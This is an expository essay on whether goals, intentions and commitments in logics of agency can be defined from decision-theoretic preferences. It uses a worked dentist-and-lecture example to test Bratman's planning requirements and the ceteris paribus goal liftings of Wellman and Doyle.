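# Preferences, Goals and Commitments: Whether a Logic of Agency Can Be Built Up from Preference

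## Two ways of describing what an agent wants

Decision theory and the logic of agency are two formal ways of describing what an agent wants. In decision theory, the agent ranks the possible outcomes of her choices from worst to best, and a theorist can attach numbers to the ranking for more precision. In a logic of agency, she has goals, intentions and commitments, each of which she either holds or does not hold at any moment. Computer scientists built such logics to specify how artificial agents should behave, and they borrowed from philosophers who had long asked how a person gets from wanting something to acting on it. Since both descriptions apply to the same agent, the question is whether her goals and commitments can be defined from her preferences or are something extra.

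### Preference orders and utility

Preference is a comparative attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts preference with one-place notions such as "good" and "is desired", which apply to a single item. The items compared here are outcomes. An outcome is a complete way for things to turn out that settles every question the agent cares about.

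A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. Decision theorists usually require this relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It is transitive if A ≽ C holds whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C do. Preferences that meet both conditions form a preference order, which places all the outcomes in a single ranking, possibly with ties.

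Both conditions can be disputed. A person may not know how to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it isn't obvious that rationality requires her to. She may not need a complete ranking anyway, since someone choosing one of five objects can leave the other four unranked if she knows which she likes best. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can sell her three swaps in a row, after which she has the stamp she began with and thirty cents less.

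A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If there are finitely many outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

### A worked example

Ana has a damaged tooth and a free afternoon. Three propositions are false now: that the dentist has repaired her tooth (r), that she has suffered the pain of treatment (p), and that she has heard a certain lecture (l). By the evening each will be either true or false, which makes eight outcomes. Ana assigns a utility of 10 to r, minus 3 to p and 6 to l, and the utility of an outcome is the sum for the propositions that are true in it.

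| Outcome | r | p | l | Utility | Ana's beliefs about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and lecture, no pain | true | false | true | 16 | Out of reach: repair brings pain, and the appointment clashes with the lecture |
| Repair, pain and lecture | true | true | true | 13 | Out of reach: the appointment clashes with the lecture |
| Repair without pain | true | false | false | 10 | Out of reach: repair brings pain |
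| Repair with pain | true | true | false | 7 | What happens if she goes to the dentist |
| Lecture only | false | false | true | 6 | What happens if she goes to the lecture |
| Pain and lecture, no repair | false | true | true | 3 | Out of reach: the appointment clashes with the lecture |
| Nothing changes | false | false | false | 0 | What happens if she stays at home |
| Pain without repair | false | true | false | −3 | Out of reach: she trusts the treatment to work |

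Her options are therefore the dentist (utility 7), the lecture (6) and home (0). She cannot bring about any of the three outcomes she would like best. No two outcomes have the same utility, so an outcome's utility can also serve as its name. The 7-world, for example, is the one with the repair and the pain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points out that summing separate values requires strong assumptions of independence between them. Ana's pain subtracts 3 from her total whether or not the treatment works and whether or not she hears the lecture, while a real person with a sore jaw might enjoy the lecture less. This simplification helps anyone trying to derive goals from utilities, because the repair, the pain and the lecture each have a fixed value. If the attempt fails even for Ana, interactions between her preferences cannot be the reason.

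### What the numbers mean

So far, the gaps between Ana's numbers have no meaning. If we knew only how she ranks the outcomes, we could renumber them from 1 for the worst to 8 for the best without losing any information. Numbers that represent only a ranking are called ordinal utilities.

To measure how much she prefers one thing to another, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought in lotteries. Offer Ana a gamble between the 10-world and the 0-world, and raise the chance of the 10-world until she finds the gamble exactly as good as a certain lecture. If that happens at a chance of 0.6, the lecture lies six tenths of the way up from 0 to 10, and so its utility is 6. The calculation behind this is expected utility, the sum of the utilities of a lottery's prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

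EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery between those two is equally good. Independence requires an agent comparing two lotteries to ignore whatever they have in common. Many sensible people violate independence in a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and decision theorists still argue over whether those people are making a mistake. Leonard Savage later dropped the assumption that the probabilities are given. He showed how to derive both a utility function, for the agent's desires, and a probability function, for her beliefs, from preferences over acts that meet more demanding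 conditions.

Expected utility depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, as a small change to Ana's case shows. If she gave the treatment only a 0.8 chance of working, with the pain certain whether or not it worked, going to the dentist would have an expected utility of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5, and the lecture, at 6, would be better. With the labels 1 to 8 instead, the 7-world gets 5, the lecture 4 and pain without repair 1. Going to the dentist then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, which makes it better than the lecture, although the order of the outcomes is the same.

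Even when the differences between utilities are meaningful, the zero point is arbitrary. We can multiply all of Ana's utilities by a positive number and add any constant, and the result represents her preferences just as well. The example puts home at 0, but if we added 100 to every utility, every outcome on the list would have a positive utility, including the pointless pain. So we can't define Ana's goals as the things with positive utility without first saying what counts as zero, and why.

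### States of mind or summaries of choice

Theorists have long disagreed about what these preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice and leave mental states out of economics. On this "revealed preference" view, saying that Ana prefers the dentist to the lecture summarises what she chooses, or would choose. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, call the general position behaviourism and defend its rival, mentalism, which holds that preferences are as real as the electrons that physicists posit without seeing. Most philosophers and decision theorists also treat a preference as a judgment that explains a choice. Functionalists take a middle position, on which a preference is whatever state plays the right part in evaluating options and moving the agent to act.

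A logic that derives goals from preferences needs preferences that exist before the agent chooses, in either the mentalist or the functionalist sense. Such a logic is meant to explain her actions by her goals, and her goals by her preferences. If her preferences were only a record of her actions, the explanation would be circular.

Ana's table raises a second difficulty for the behaviourist. She believes that five of its eight outcomes are not open to her, so no choice she makes this afternoon could show how she ranks them. Yet to say that she doesn't want the pain, we need her ranking of a painless repair above a painful one. A behaviourist can answer that Ana would tell us her ranking if we asked, and that telling us is behaviour too. This reply is consistent with behaviourism, but her answer is useful only because we take it to report a preference she already had.

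The functionalist reading is probably more convenient for logicians than the mentalist one, because it allows machines to have preferences. Mentalists tend to group machines with plants and institutions, as things that may behave as if they ranked their options but lack the mental states needed to do so.

### Possible worlds and normal operators

Logicians of agency work with possible worlds. A model consists of a set of worlds, an assignment of which propositions are true at each, and one or more accessibility relations between worlds. PhilPapers' *Semantics for Modal Logic* says that in Kripke semantics, "necessarily A" is true at a world if and only if A is true at all worlds accessible from it. The choice of relation determines the kind of necessity. If the accessible worlds are those that fit what an agent believes, "necessarily A" means "the agent believes that A".

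Ana's eight outcomes can serve as the worlds. The ones she thinks may come about are the 7-world, the 6-world and the 0-world. She believes that if she gets the repair she gets the pain, because this is true in all three. She also believes that the repair and the lecture exclude each other, because none of the three contains both. She gets the repair in only one of them, so she neither believes that she will get it nor believes that she won't. In each of these worlds r and p are either both true or both false, so an operator whose accessible worlds all come from this set holds of both or of neither.

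An operator with this kind of semantics is a *normal* modal operator. Write □ for it. Two principles mark it out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* builds the basic system K from them:

- Distribution: if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem of the logic, so is □A.

Distribution and necessitation both follow directly from the semantics. If A and "A implies B" are true at every accessible world, then so is B. A logical truth is true at every world, including all the accessible ones. When □ means "she knows that", distribution means that her knowledge is closed under known implication, so if she knows A and knows that A implies B, she also knows B. By necessitation, she also knows every theorem. No person's knowledge meets these conditions, though the contents of a well-kept database might.

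The same two principles seem much less plausible for wanting. Let the accessible worlds be the ones the agent finds desirable, so that □A means "she wishes that A". If pain accompanies the repair in all those worlds, an agent who wishes for the repair wishes for the pain. She also wishes for every logical truth, including that it will either rain or not rain.

### From a ranking to a goal

Ana's utilities specify how the lecture compares with the dentist, and a painful repair with a painless one, down to the exact gamble at which she would switch. But they don't distinguish what she is trying to achieve from what she would merely be glad of. If we learn instead that the repair is her goal, we know what she is trying to achieve, but not whether she would put up with twice the pain for it or give it up for a better lecture.

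The obvious way to derive wishes from preferences is to choose a cut-off, call the worlds above it desirable, and say that Ana wishes for whatever is true in all of them. If the cut-off is 13, only the two best worlds count, and she wishes for both the repair and the lecture, which she believes she cannot have together. If it is 7, the repair is true in all four worlds above the line but the lecture is true in only two, so she wishes for the repair alone. If it is 6, the world with only the lecture also counts, although her tooth is as bad as ever there, and she wishes only for at least one of the two. Her preferences are the same in all three cases, and they don't determine where the cut-off should be.

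Defining her goal as whatever her best option brings about does not help either. The dentist is her best option by only one point. If a better speaker takes over and the lecture becomes worth 8, her best option changes, and so does her goal under this definition. People who have made up their minds do not usually change goals this easily, and philosophers of action, especially Michael Bratman, think they would be worse off if they did. The definition would also make pain one of her goals, because the dentist brings about pain as well as a repair.

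### The bottom-up programme

*Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, by the Utrecht computer scientists van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, is the most systematic attempt to build up the second description. It uses a logic of knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities, which gave the framework its name. The construction was meant to be "strictly bottom up", starting with wishes, defining goals from wishes, and introducing commitments by way of goals. It was also meant to be faithful, "to a certain degree", to what philosophers had learnt about practical reasoning, the process by which an agent concludes that she should do something because of what she would like to be the case.

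The first aim came partly from dissatisfaction with other logicians' approaches. Some had taken goals, or desires and intentions, as primitive, and others had dealt with commitments alone. Some had defined the intention to do an action as the goal of having done it, which van Linder and colleagues regarded as a circular trick. They also argued that psychology seems to trace goals and commitments to something more basic. But they cited only Aristotle on the pursuit of knowledge and Freud on libido and aggression, and then simply assumed that every agent, human or artificial, has some fundamental motivational attitude, whatever it may be. This is thin support for the programme, and a better argument would be that it works.

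Ana's tooth is based on one of their examples, an agent that wants its teeth restored but does not want the pain that inevitably goes with it. Her clash of appointments also comes, in effect, from them, because they insist that an agent must select among its wishes, which can easily conflict with one another or require more resources than it has.

They start, however, from an attitude towards one proposition at a time, rather than a preference order in the decision theorist's sense. An earlier version, *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents* (van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, 1996), called this attitude "preference". In the KARO version it became "wish", a normal operator over a relation that leads from each world to the worlds the agent finds desirable, or more desirable. The relation need not be complete or transitive, and it does not represent strength of desire. Someone who starts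 from Ana's utilities therefore has to decide which worlds are desirable before applying their first definition.

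## What practical philosophy requires of goals and commitments

Van Linder and colleagues promised to follow the philosophy of practical reasoning only to a certain degree. Judging how far they succeeded requires knowing what philosophers expect of goals and commitments, and why. Seven requirements matter here, and the usual form of most of them comes from one theory of why people make plans.

### Why limited agents make plans

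Michael Bratman set out this theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) summarizes the theory and gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of waiting until it is time to act. The first is that deliberation takes time and effort, and both may be short when the moment comes. If Ana decides in the morning, her thinking then can shape what she does in the afternoon. The second is that intentions help her coordinate with other people and with her own later activities. The dentist needs to know that she is coming, and she can't arrange to meet a friend at five until she knows where she will be.

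Such plans are partial because the agent fills in the details as she goes. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport. His intention gives him a problem to solve, and so determines which options are relevant. An afternoon limousine would solve it, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out without weighing its merits. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit, and he compares speed and convenience with cost only for these two. Prior intentions thus provide what he calls a "filter of admissibility" on options, and his preferences decide only among the options that pass it.

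An option that conflicts with what an agent now intends and believes may still pass the filter if adopting it would change her beliefs and remove the conflict. Suppose Ana believes that her bicycle will stay in the cellar all afternoon, only because she has no plan to use it. Cycling to the dentist conflicts with this belief, but she would give the belief up if she decided to cycle, so the conflict is no reason to rule cycling out. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig 2015) includes this qualification in its account of Bratman's theory.

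Bratman takes an intention to be a state of mind in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson's early work instead treated talk of an agent's intention as a way of redescribing her action in terms of a desire and a belief.

### Consistency with belief and agglomeration

A plan that cannot succeed is no use for coordination. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, derives from this a demand he calls strong consistency, which says that an agent should be able to combine all her intentions into one plan that could succeed if her beliefs are true.

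This demand can be split in two. The first part, consistency with belief, applies to each intention separately. Ana prefers a painless repair to anything she thinks she can get, and she can reasonably wish for it, but she can't rationally intend it because she believes that repair brings pain. The second part, agglomeration, applies to her intentions taken together. She could rationally intend either the repair or the lecture, but not both, because she believes she can't do both.

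Desires don't have to meet either requirement. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, even if he knew he couldn't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

A normal operator guarantees agglomeration trivially. If □A and □B hold, then A and B are both true at every accessible world, so □(A ∧ B) holds. An agent who intended the repair and the lecture would automatically intend the two together, and her mistake would show up as a conflict between this combined intention and her beliefs. Bratman's demand is weaker in one respect, since the agent must be able to combine her intentions but need not have done so yet.

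It isn't obvious that goals must agglomerate too. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to guide a missile into a target in each. If he is about to hit both targets, the machines shut down, so he knows that he can't hit both. But both games are difficult and there is a reward for hitting either target, so he improves his chances by trying for both. Suppose he hits the first one. He seems to have hit it intentionally, although he was trying just as hard to hit the other. If hitting a target intentionally required intending to hit it, he would have had to intend both hits, which would violate strong consistency. Since his strategy is sensible, Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing.

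He was still aiming at each hit, and in that sense each was a goal. So a theory can let goals conflict without failing for that reason, but it fails if it lets an agent rationally hold conflicting intentions.

### Means and ends

Since plans are partial, an agent has to fill them in before too late a stage. Means-end coherence, as Bratman states it, requires her sub-plans to be at least as extensive as she believes is *now* required to do what she plans. Suppose Ana has an appointment at three. She need not decide at breakfast whether to take the tram or the bicycle, but if she is still at home at ten to three with no idea how to get there, her plan is incoherent and will fail as surely as one whose parts contradict each other.

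Philosophers before Bratman had discussed the step from end to means under the name of practical inference, and some hoped to find a logic for it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a well-known version. Walton, in *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, quotes an example from 1972, which in the third person goes like this:

1. The agent wants to make a hut habitable.
2. The hut won't become habitable unless she heats it.
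3. So she must heat it.

The first premise of von Wright's practical inference states the agent's end, which he sometimes described as a want and sometimes, as in the abstract of *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972), as an intention. The second premise states a means that she considers necessary to that end. The conclusion in the abstract is roughly that she goes on to do what is necessary. Walton reports that von Wright denied that the premises entail her behaviour. Von Wright thought that the pattern, where it is conclusive, is a way of understanding what people do.

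How safe a practical inference is depends on whether its first line states a want or an intention. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues that even the inference from a desired end to a necessary means is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it, because a rational plan may leave some desires unsatisfied. If Ana wants to hear the lecture and can't hear it without going to the lecture hall, it doesn't follow that she must go there. If she intends to hear it, she has already set the competing wants aside, so the inference is much safer.

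The second line is more restrictive, since planning usually finds *a* way to reach an end but seldom the only way. *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason 2016) illustrates this with Aristotle's example of a doctor, which the British philosopher Anthony Kenny had discussed. The doctor wants to heal a patient. The patient will recover if his humours are balanced, they will be balanced if he is heated, and he will be heated if the doctor rubs him, so the doctor rubs him. This reasoning is not deductively valid, because we cannot infer S from P, Q → P, R → Q and S → R.

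Von Wright's version replaces every "if" with "unless" and reverses the arrows. We can then infer S from P, P → Q, Q → R and R → S, but the premises are hard to believe, since there is surely more than one way to warm a patient. As Thomason points out, von Wright's pattern leaves out the choice between alternative means, which is characteristic of this kind of reasoning. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, agrees that an agent can deduce a necessary means from her end, but holds that a choice among several possible means normally expresses her preferences and isn't a deduction. In Ana's case, going to the dentist is necessary for the repair, and either taking the tram or cycling is sufficient for getting there. Means-end coherence requires her to intend the visit and to settle on some way of getting there in time, but it doesn't determine which way.

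In *Practical Inference* (1966), Kenny changed the standard of validity instead of the premises. Ordinary deduction preserves truth, but Kenny argued that practical reasoning should preserve satisfactoriness, so that it never leads from a plan that is satisfactory for some purpose to one that is not. A plan is satisfactory for a purpose if carrying it out would achieve the purpose. This reverses the direction of implication, so the agent can infer a means M from an end E when M implies E. The doctor's reasoning is therefore acceptable as it stands, as is the reasoning of a doctor who uses hot blankets.

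This also explains why an extra premise can overturn a practical conclusion, which never happens in a valid deduction. If Ana wanted only to be rid of a damaged tooth, having all her teeth out would be a satisfactory plan. It stops being one when we add that she wants to keep the rest. Thomason doubts that Kenny's account of validity matches the reasoning, and the theory seems too permissive to explain why anyone would choose one satisfactory plan over another. But Kenny was right that in most planning the means implies the end. The end implies the means only when there is no alternative.

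### What an agent foresees

Ana intends to have her tooth repaired and expects it to hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. Meyer and colleagues use the example of the dentist to explain why someone can intend A and believe that A implies B without intending B.

Ana's behaviour is the reason for denying that she intends the pain. An agent who intends something looks for ways to bring it about, rules out options that would prevent it, and tries to make it happen. Ana does none of this for the pain. She doesn't wonder how to make sure the treatment hurts, and if the dentist unexpectedly offered her an anaesthetic that worked, she would take it without feeling that her plan had gone wrong. Philosophers often argue over harder cases, such as two bombers who expect the same civilian deaths although only one aims at them.

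This requirement is hard to combine with means-end coherence. Ana has to intend the visit to the dentist because she believes there will be no repair without it. She also believes there will be no repair without pain. In every world she thinks may come about, the visit and the repair both come with pain. A logician who defines her intentions by a normal operator over those worlds therefore can't count the visit as intended without counting the pain too.

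John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, includes the missing element in his statement of the requirement in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). Roughly, an agent who intends an end must intend a means if she believes that without the means the end would fail *because of that*, and that the means won't come about unless she intends it. If Ana stays away from the dentist, her tooth stays damaged because she stayed away, but if there is no pain, the absence of pain is not what leaves the tooth damaged. So a theory that meets both requirements has to represent which things depend on others, as well as which things occur together.

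### Selection, stability and control

An agent whose wants conflict has to choose which to pursue and which to set aside, at least for now. Her preferences don't always determine the choice. As Bratman observes, people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that are equally attractive given their desires and beliefs. If the lecture were worth 7 to Ana instead of 6, she would be indifferent between it and the dentist, and she would still have to decide. Holton (2009), in *Bratman on Intention*, counts resolving such ties among the benefits of forming intentions, along with resolving cases in which the agent can't rank the options at all because they are incommensurable.

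Selecting an option is more than preferring it, even when there is no tie. With the original numbers, Ana can know at breakfast that the dentist is better by a point and still not have decided what to do. Holton asks whether a judgment about what is best could cut deliberation short as well as an intention does. Perhaps it could if Ana treated the judgment as settling the matter, but then she would have done something very like forming an intention.

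Once Ana has decided, she should not keep reopening the question. Bratman argues that plans would do little to help people coordinate or save thought if people constantly reconsidered them. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what the agent finds desirable given her present information. On this view, she has no general reason to stick to it if that information turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering has drawbacks. Suppose a better speaker takes over after Ana has decided, and the lecture becomes worth 8. If she reconsidered, she would switch and gain 1. But she would have to cancel the appointment, look for a ticket and rearrange her evening, and if that trouble amounts to a loss of 2, she does better not to reconsider. If the lecture had become worth 12, the gain of 5 would have justified the trouble.

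Ana can't do this calculation every time without spending the effort she is trying to save. So people mostly rely on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, and Bratman thinks it is reasonable not to reconsider when the habit behind it serves the agent's desires well enough in the long run. But some changes require an agent to reconsider whatever her habits, as when the dentist falls ill and Ana comes to believe that she can't have the repair today.

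Meyer and colleagues give a stricter summary of Bratman's theory, in which an agent abandons an intention only if she has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has given up another intention that it served. By that rule, Ana would keep her appointment even if the lecture became worth 100. In Bratman's own text, a relevant change in an agent's beliefs or desires can also give her occasion to reconsider. A theory can therefore fail the test of stability either by making an agent's goals follow every small change in her utilities or by making them too hard to give up.

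The last requirement is control of conduct. When an agent sees that the time to act has come, she normally does what she intends, or at least tries to. Meyer and colleagues, following Bratman, call both desires and intentions "pro-attitudes", meaning that they motivate action, but intentions control conduct while desires only potentially influence it. Ana has to weigh her desire to hear the lecture against her desire for a sound tooth, and it may lose. Once she has weighed them and intends to see the dentist, she only has to notice that it is half past two and leave. Someone can have a wish and never act on it, but if she regularly did nothing about her supposed intentions when the time came, we would doubt that she had them.

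### Are these requirements real norms?

Bratman regards his requirements as demands of rationality. According to a review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people who disregard them show incompetence. Other philosophers have asked whether anyone has a reason to be coherent for its own sake. Suppose Ana intends to smash the dentist's window and believes she needs a brick to do it. Means-end coherence seems to require her to get a brick, but it would be odd if that gave her a reason to get one.

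Broome's answer depends on what "requires" applies to. On a narrow reading, if Ana intends to smash the window and believes she must get a brick to do it, rationality requires her to intend to get one. On Broome's wide reading, rationality requires that whole conditional to be true of her, and she can make it true by giving up the plan to smash the window. So the requirement gives her no reason to get a brick. Broome believes requirements like this are genuine norms, although he concedes that he can't prove it.

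Niko Kolodny objects in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that the wide reading misdescribes how people reason. Someone who believes she ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to can reason from her belief to an intention. She can't reason from her lack of an intention to the conclusion that she needn't go. Yet on the wide reading either change would satisfy the requirement. Kolodny therefore prefers the narrow reading, and he denies that we have reason to comply with rational requirements as such. If we did, merely believing that one ought to do something would create a reason to do it. He argues that the requirements seem to bind us because anyone who believes she has a reason to do something will naturally feel pressure to do it.

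In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), Kolodny goes further and denies that there are separate requirements of consistency and coherence among intentions. On this view, when a person's intentions conflict, her mistake is holding at least one intention that her reasons don't support, and the conflict is only a sign of that mistake. If Ana intends to go to both the dentist and the lecture, one of those intentions is pointless, because she can't carry out both.

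Broome can reply to the first objection by distinguishing requirements, which determine which combinations of attitudes are irrational, from rules of reasoning, which determine how to get out of those combinations. His paper *Practical Reasoning and Inference* describes reasoning as applying rules, which a person may follow without knowing them explicitly and which may be incorrect. On that account, the asymmetry Kolodny points to could belong to the rules, in which case it would not count against the requirement.

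Bratman at first argued that plans should be coherent because coherent plans help people get what they want. This argument is open to the objection J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, that following a useful rule when breaking it would do better looks like mere "rule-worship". In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), Bratman argued instead that an agent whose plans are incoherent has no clear standpoint from which to govern her own life, so anyone with a reason to govern herself has a reason to be coherent. This will persuade only those who accept that the agent has such a reason to govern herself.

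Ties are a problem for Kolodny too. If the lecture and the dentist were both worth 7, Ana's reasons would support either intention equally, and neither would be a mistake on its own. Kolodny can answer that Ana's reasons don't support holding both intentions, since one is bound to be wasted. That seems right, but it means the fault lies in the combination, which is close to what a defender of agglomeration believes.

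If Kolodny is right, agents have no reason to obey consistency with belief, agglomeration and means-end coherence for their own sake. A logician could still keep these conditions as a description of an agent who responds well to her reasons, and anyone designing an agent that must coordinate its activities would still have a practical reason to build them in.

The distinction between the intended and the foreseen would still be required, as would control of conduct, because both concern what an intention is. Selection would still be required because agents have more wants than they can satisfy. Stability would be too, since Bratman treats it as a defining feature of intention and defends it by its effects on the satisfaction of the agent's desires. A bottom-up definition that violates any of these four requirements therefore has a problem whichever side of the dispute is right.

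In the table, Ana has decided on the dentist.

| Test | What it requires | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with belief | An agent does not intend what she believes impossible | She may wish for a painless repair but not intend it |
| Agglomeration | She can combine her intentions into one plan that she believes possible | She may intend the repair or the lecture, but not both |
| Means-end coherence | She intends the means she believes necessary, and finds a sufficient way in time | She intends to go to the dentist, and chooses the tram or the bicycle before she has to leave |
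| Intended and foreseen | She need not intend what she expects to follow from her plan | She expects the pain but does not intend it |
| Selection | She settles which of her conflicting wants to pursue | She pursues the repair and gives up the lecture, and would have to choose even if each were worth 7 |
| Stability | She does not reconsider at every small change, but does so when her plan becomes impossible | She keeps the appointment when the lecture becomes worth 8, and thinks again if the dentist falls ill |
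| Control of conduct | When the time comes, she normally does what she intends, or tries to | At half past two she sets off |

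## Deriving goals from a ranking of outcomes

A preference order ranks complete outcomes, but a goal is a single proposition, which may be true in many of them. Ana's tooth is repaired in four of the eight worlds in her table, and some of these are much better than others. To say that she prefers the repair to its absence, we need a rule, called a *lifting*, that turns a ranking of worlds into a ranking of propositions. We can then count a proposition as a goal if it ranks above its negation.

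Computer scientists worked out the main liftings from preferences to goals in the early 1990s because they were dissatisfied with planning programs. A typical planner's goal was a condition that each possible state either met or didn't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that such a goal gives no basis for choosing among plans that would achieve it, and no guidance if none would. They treated preference as fundamental and goals as a convenient approximation to it. They acknowledged that adopting a goal also involves some commitment to pursuing it, but they defined only the sense in which a goal is desirable.

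### Every world against every world

The simplest lifting ranks one proposition at least as high as another if every world where the first is true is at least as good as every world where the second is true. If P and Q are the two sets of worlds:

P ≽ Q if and only if m ≽ m′ for every world m in P and every world m′ in Q

Ana's worst world with a repair has utility 7 and her best world without one has utility 6, so r ranks above its negation. The lecture fails the test because hearing it with an aching, unrepaired tooth (3) is worse than a painless repair without it (10). The absence of pain also fails, because staying at home (0) is worse than having the repair, the pain and the lecture (13). Of Ana's three propositions and their negations, only the repair passes, and the repair is what we would like to call her goal.

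But Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, introduced this lifting only to reject it. Suppose that r and l were both goals in this sense. The 7-world has the repair without the lecture, and the 6-world has the lecture without the repair. The 7-world would be at least as good as the 6-world because r is a goal, and the 6-world would be at least as good as the 7-world because l is a goal. Ana would therefore have to be indifferent between them and, by the same reasoning, among all the worlds with exactly one of the two. An agent with several independent goals could distinguish total success, partial success and total failure, but could not prefer one partial success to another. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of someone who thinks high pay better than low pay and short hours better than long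 ones. On this reading, a well-paid job with long hours would have to be as good as a badly paid job with short hours.

Ana isn't indifferent between any two worlds, so she can't have two independent goals of this kind. The compound propositions that pass form a chain in which each entails the next. The repair together with the lecture is one of them, since 13 beats 10, but the lecture alone is not. Each proposition in the chain is true in exactly the worlds above some line in the ranking. With the cut-off method we had to choose one line between desirable and undesirable worlds, whereas under this lifting every possible line gives a goal.

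The repair also qualifies as a goal by only one point, so it would stop being a goal if the lecture became worth 8. A definition of intention this sensitive to small changes in value would fail the test of stability.

### Other things being equal

Both 1991 papers replace this lifting with ceteris paribus preference, in which we compare only worlds that are alike in every other respect. In Wellman and Doyle's version, a proposition γ is a goal under the following condition:

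goal(γ) if and only if (γ, rest) ≽ (¬γ, rest) for every way of fixing the rest

Here "rest" means everything else that describes the outcome, and we skip any comparison in which one of the two combinations is impossible. The goal is strict if at least one of the comparisons is a strict preference. Requiring goals to be strict avoids the transference problem, in which anything inevitable counts as a goal. A logical truth is trivially a goal, since there is no world without it to compare, but it is never a strict goal.

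The repair, the lecture and the absence of pain each raise Ana's utility when the other two propositions are held fixed, so all three are strict goals. They are true together only in the 16-world, which she believes is unattainable. This conflict is permissible if the three are desires, but intending all three would violate agglomeration.

As Wellman and Doyle point out, achieving a goal in this sense needn't make the agent better off, because it may bring other things with it. If Ana goes to the lecture, she achieves one of her goals but ends up a point worse off than if she had gone to the dentist.

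They also work out how much of the ranking we could recover from the goals alone. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals leave out. This rule settles 19 of the 28 pairs of worlds in Ana's table. Among the three worlds she thinks may come about, however, it shows only that the lecture is better than staying at home. At the dentist she gets the repair and the pain, and at home she gets neither, so each satisfies a goal that the other doesn't. Someone who knew her goals but not her utilities therefore couldn't tell her whether to see the dentist or stay at home.

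Doyle, Shoham and Wellman try to fill this gap by comparing any two propositions, not just a proposition and its negation. They call p desired over q if a world with p but not q is always at least as good as a world with q but not p, provided the two worlds agree on everything irrelevant to p and q. Ana desires the repair over the lecture, since the repair is worth 10 against 6 without pain and 7 against 3 with it. But this comparison holds the pain fixed, while her actual choice affects whether she has pain. If the lecture were worth 8 without pain and 5 with it, she would still desire the repair over the lecture (10 against 8, and 7 against 5), although the lecture would be her best option.

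The relation isn't transitive either. Any proposition and a logical truth are trivially desired over each other, because there are no worlds to compare. So pain is desired over a logical truth, and a logical truth over the repair, but pain isn't desired over the repair.

The meaning of "everything else" depends on the attributes we use to describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle call this choice a framing and illustrate it with a person who likes to wear a raincoat in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. If we describe outcomes by whether he wears the coat and whether he is out in the rain, neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal. Suppose we instead describe them partly by "wearing the coat while not in the rain" and "not wearing it while not in the rain". When he isn't in the rain, we can no longer vary whether he wears the coat without also varying one of these attributes. Only the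 comparisons in the rain are left, so wearing the coat becomes a goal.

This doesn't affect Ana's three goals as long as we consider all eight worlds, because a goal under a framing that allows every combination of attributes is a goal under every framing. But suppose we drop the five worlds she believes won't come about. Then r and l are enough to tell the other three apart, and comparing the 7-world with the 0-world makes the repair a strict goal. But p and l also tell them apart, and if we use those instead, the same comparison makes the pain a strict goal.

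### Which planning steps preserve goals

Planners often derive new goals from old ones. To achieve a conjunction, for instance, they commonly make each part a goal and plan for it separately. Wellman and Doyle ask which of these derivations are valid when goals have the ceteris paribus meaning. They prove that if γ is a goal, then "γ and δ" and "γ or δ" are also goals for any proposition δ, provided that we choose a suitable framing. But γ need not be a goal when "γ and δ" or "γ or δ" is one. Even if γ and δ are both goals, their conjunction can fail to be a goal under some framings.

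Doyle and colleagues give a ranking of outcomes on which a conjunction is a goal but neither conjunct is. A dental repair that consists of drilling out the decay and filling the hole can have this ranking. Ana likes having both done best, then having neither, then a filling on top of the decay, and she likes an open hole least. Having both is a goal. Drilling isn't, because without a filling she would rather not be drilled, and filling isn't, because without the drilling she would rather not be filled. A planner that treats the two steps as independent goals and manages only the drilling leaves her with an open hole, the outcome she likes least.

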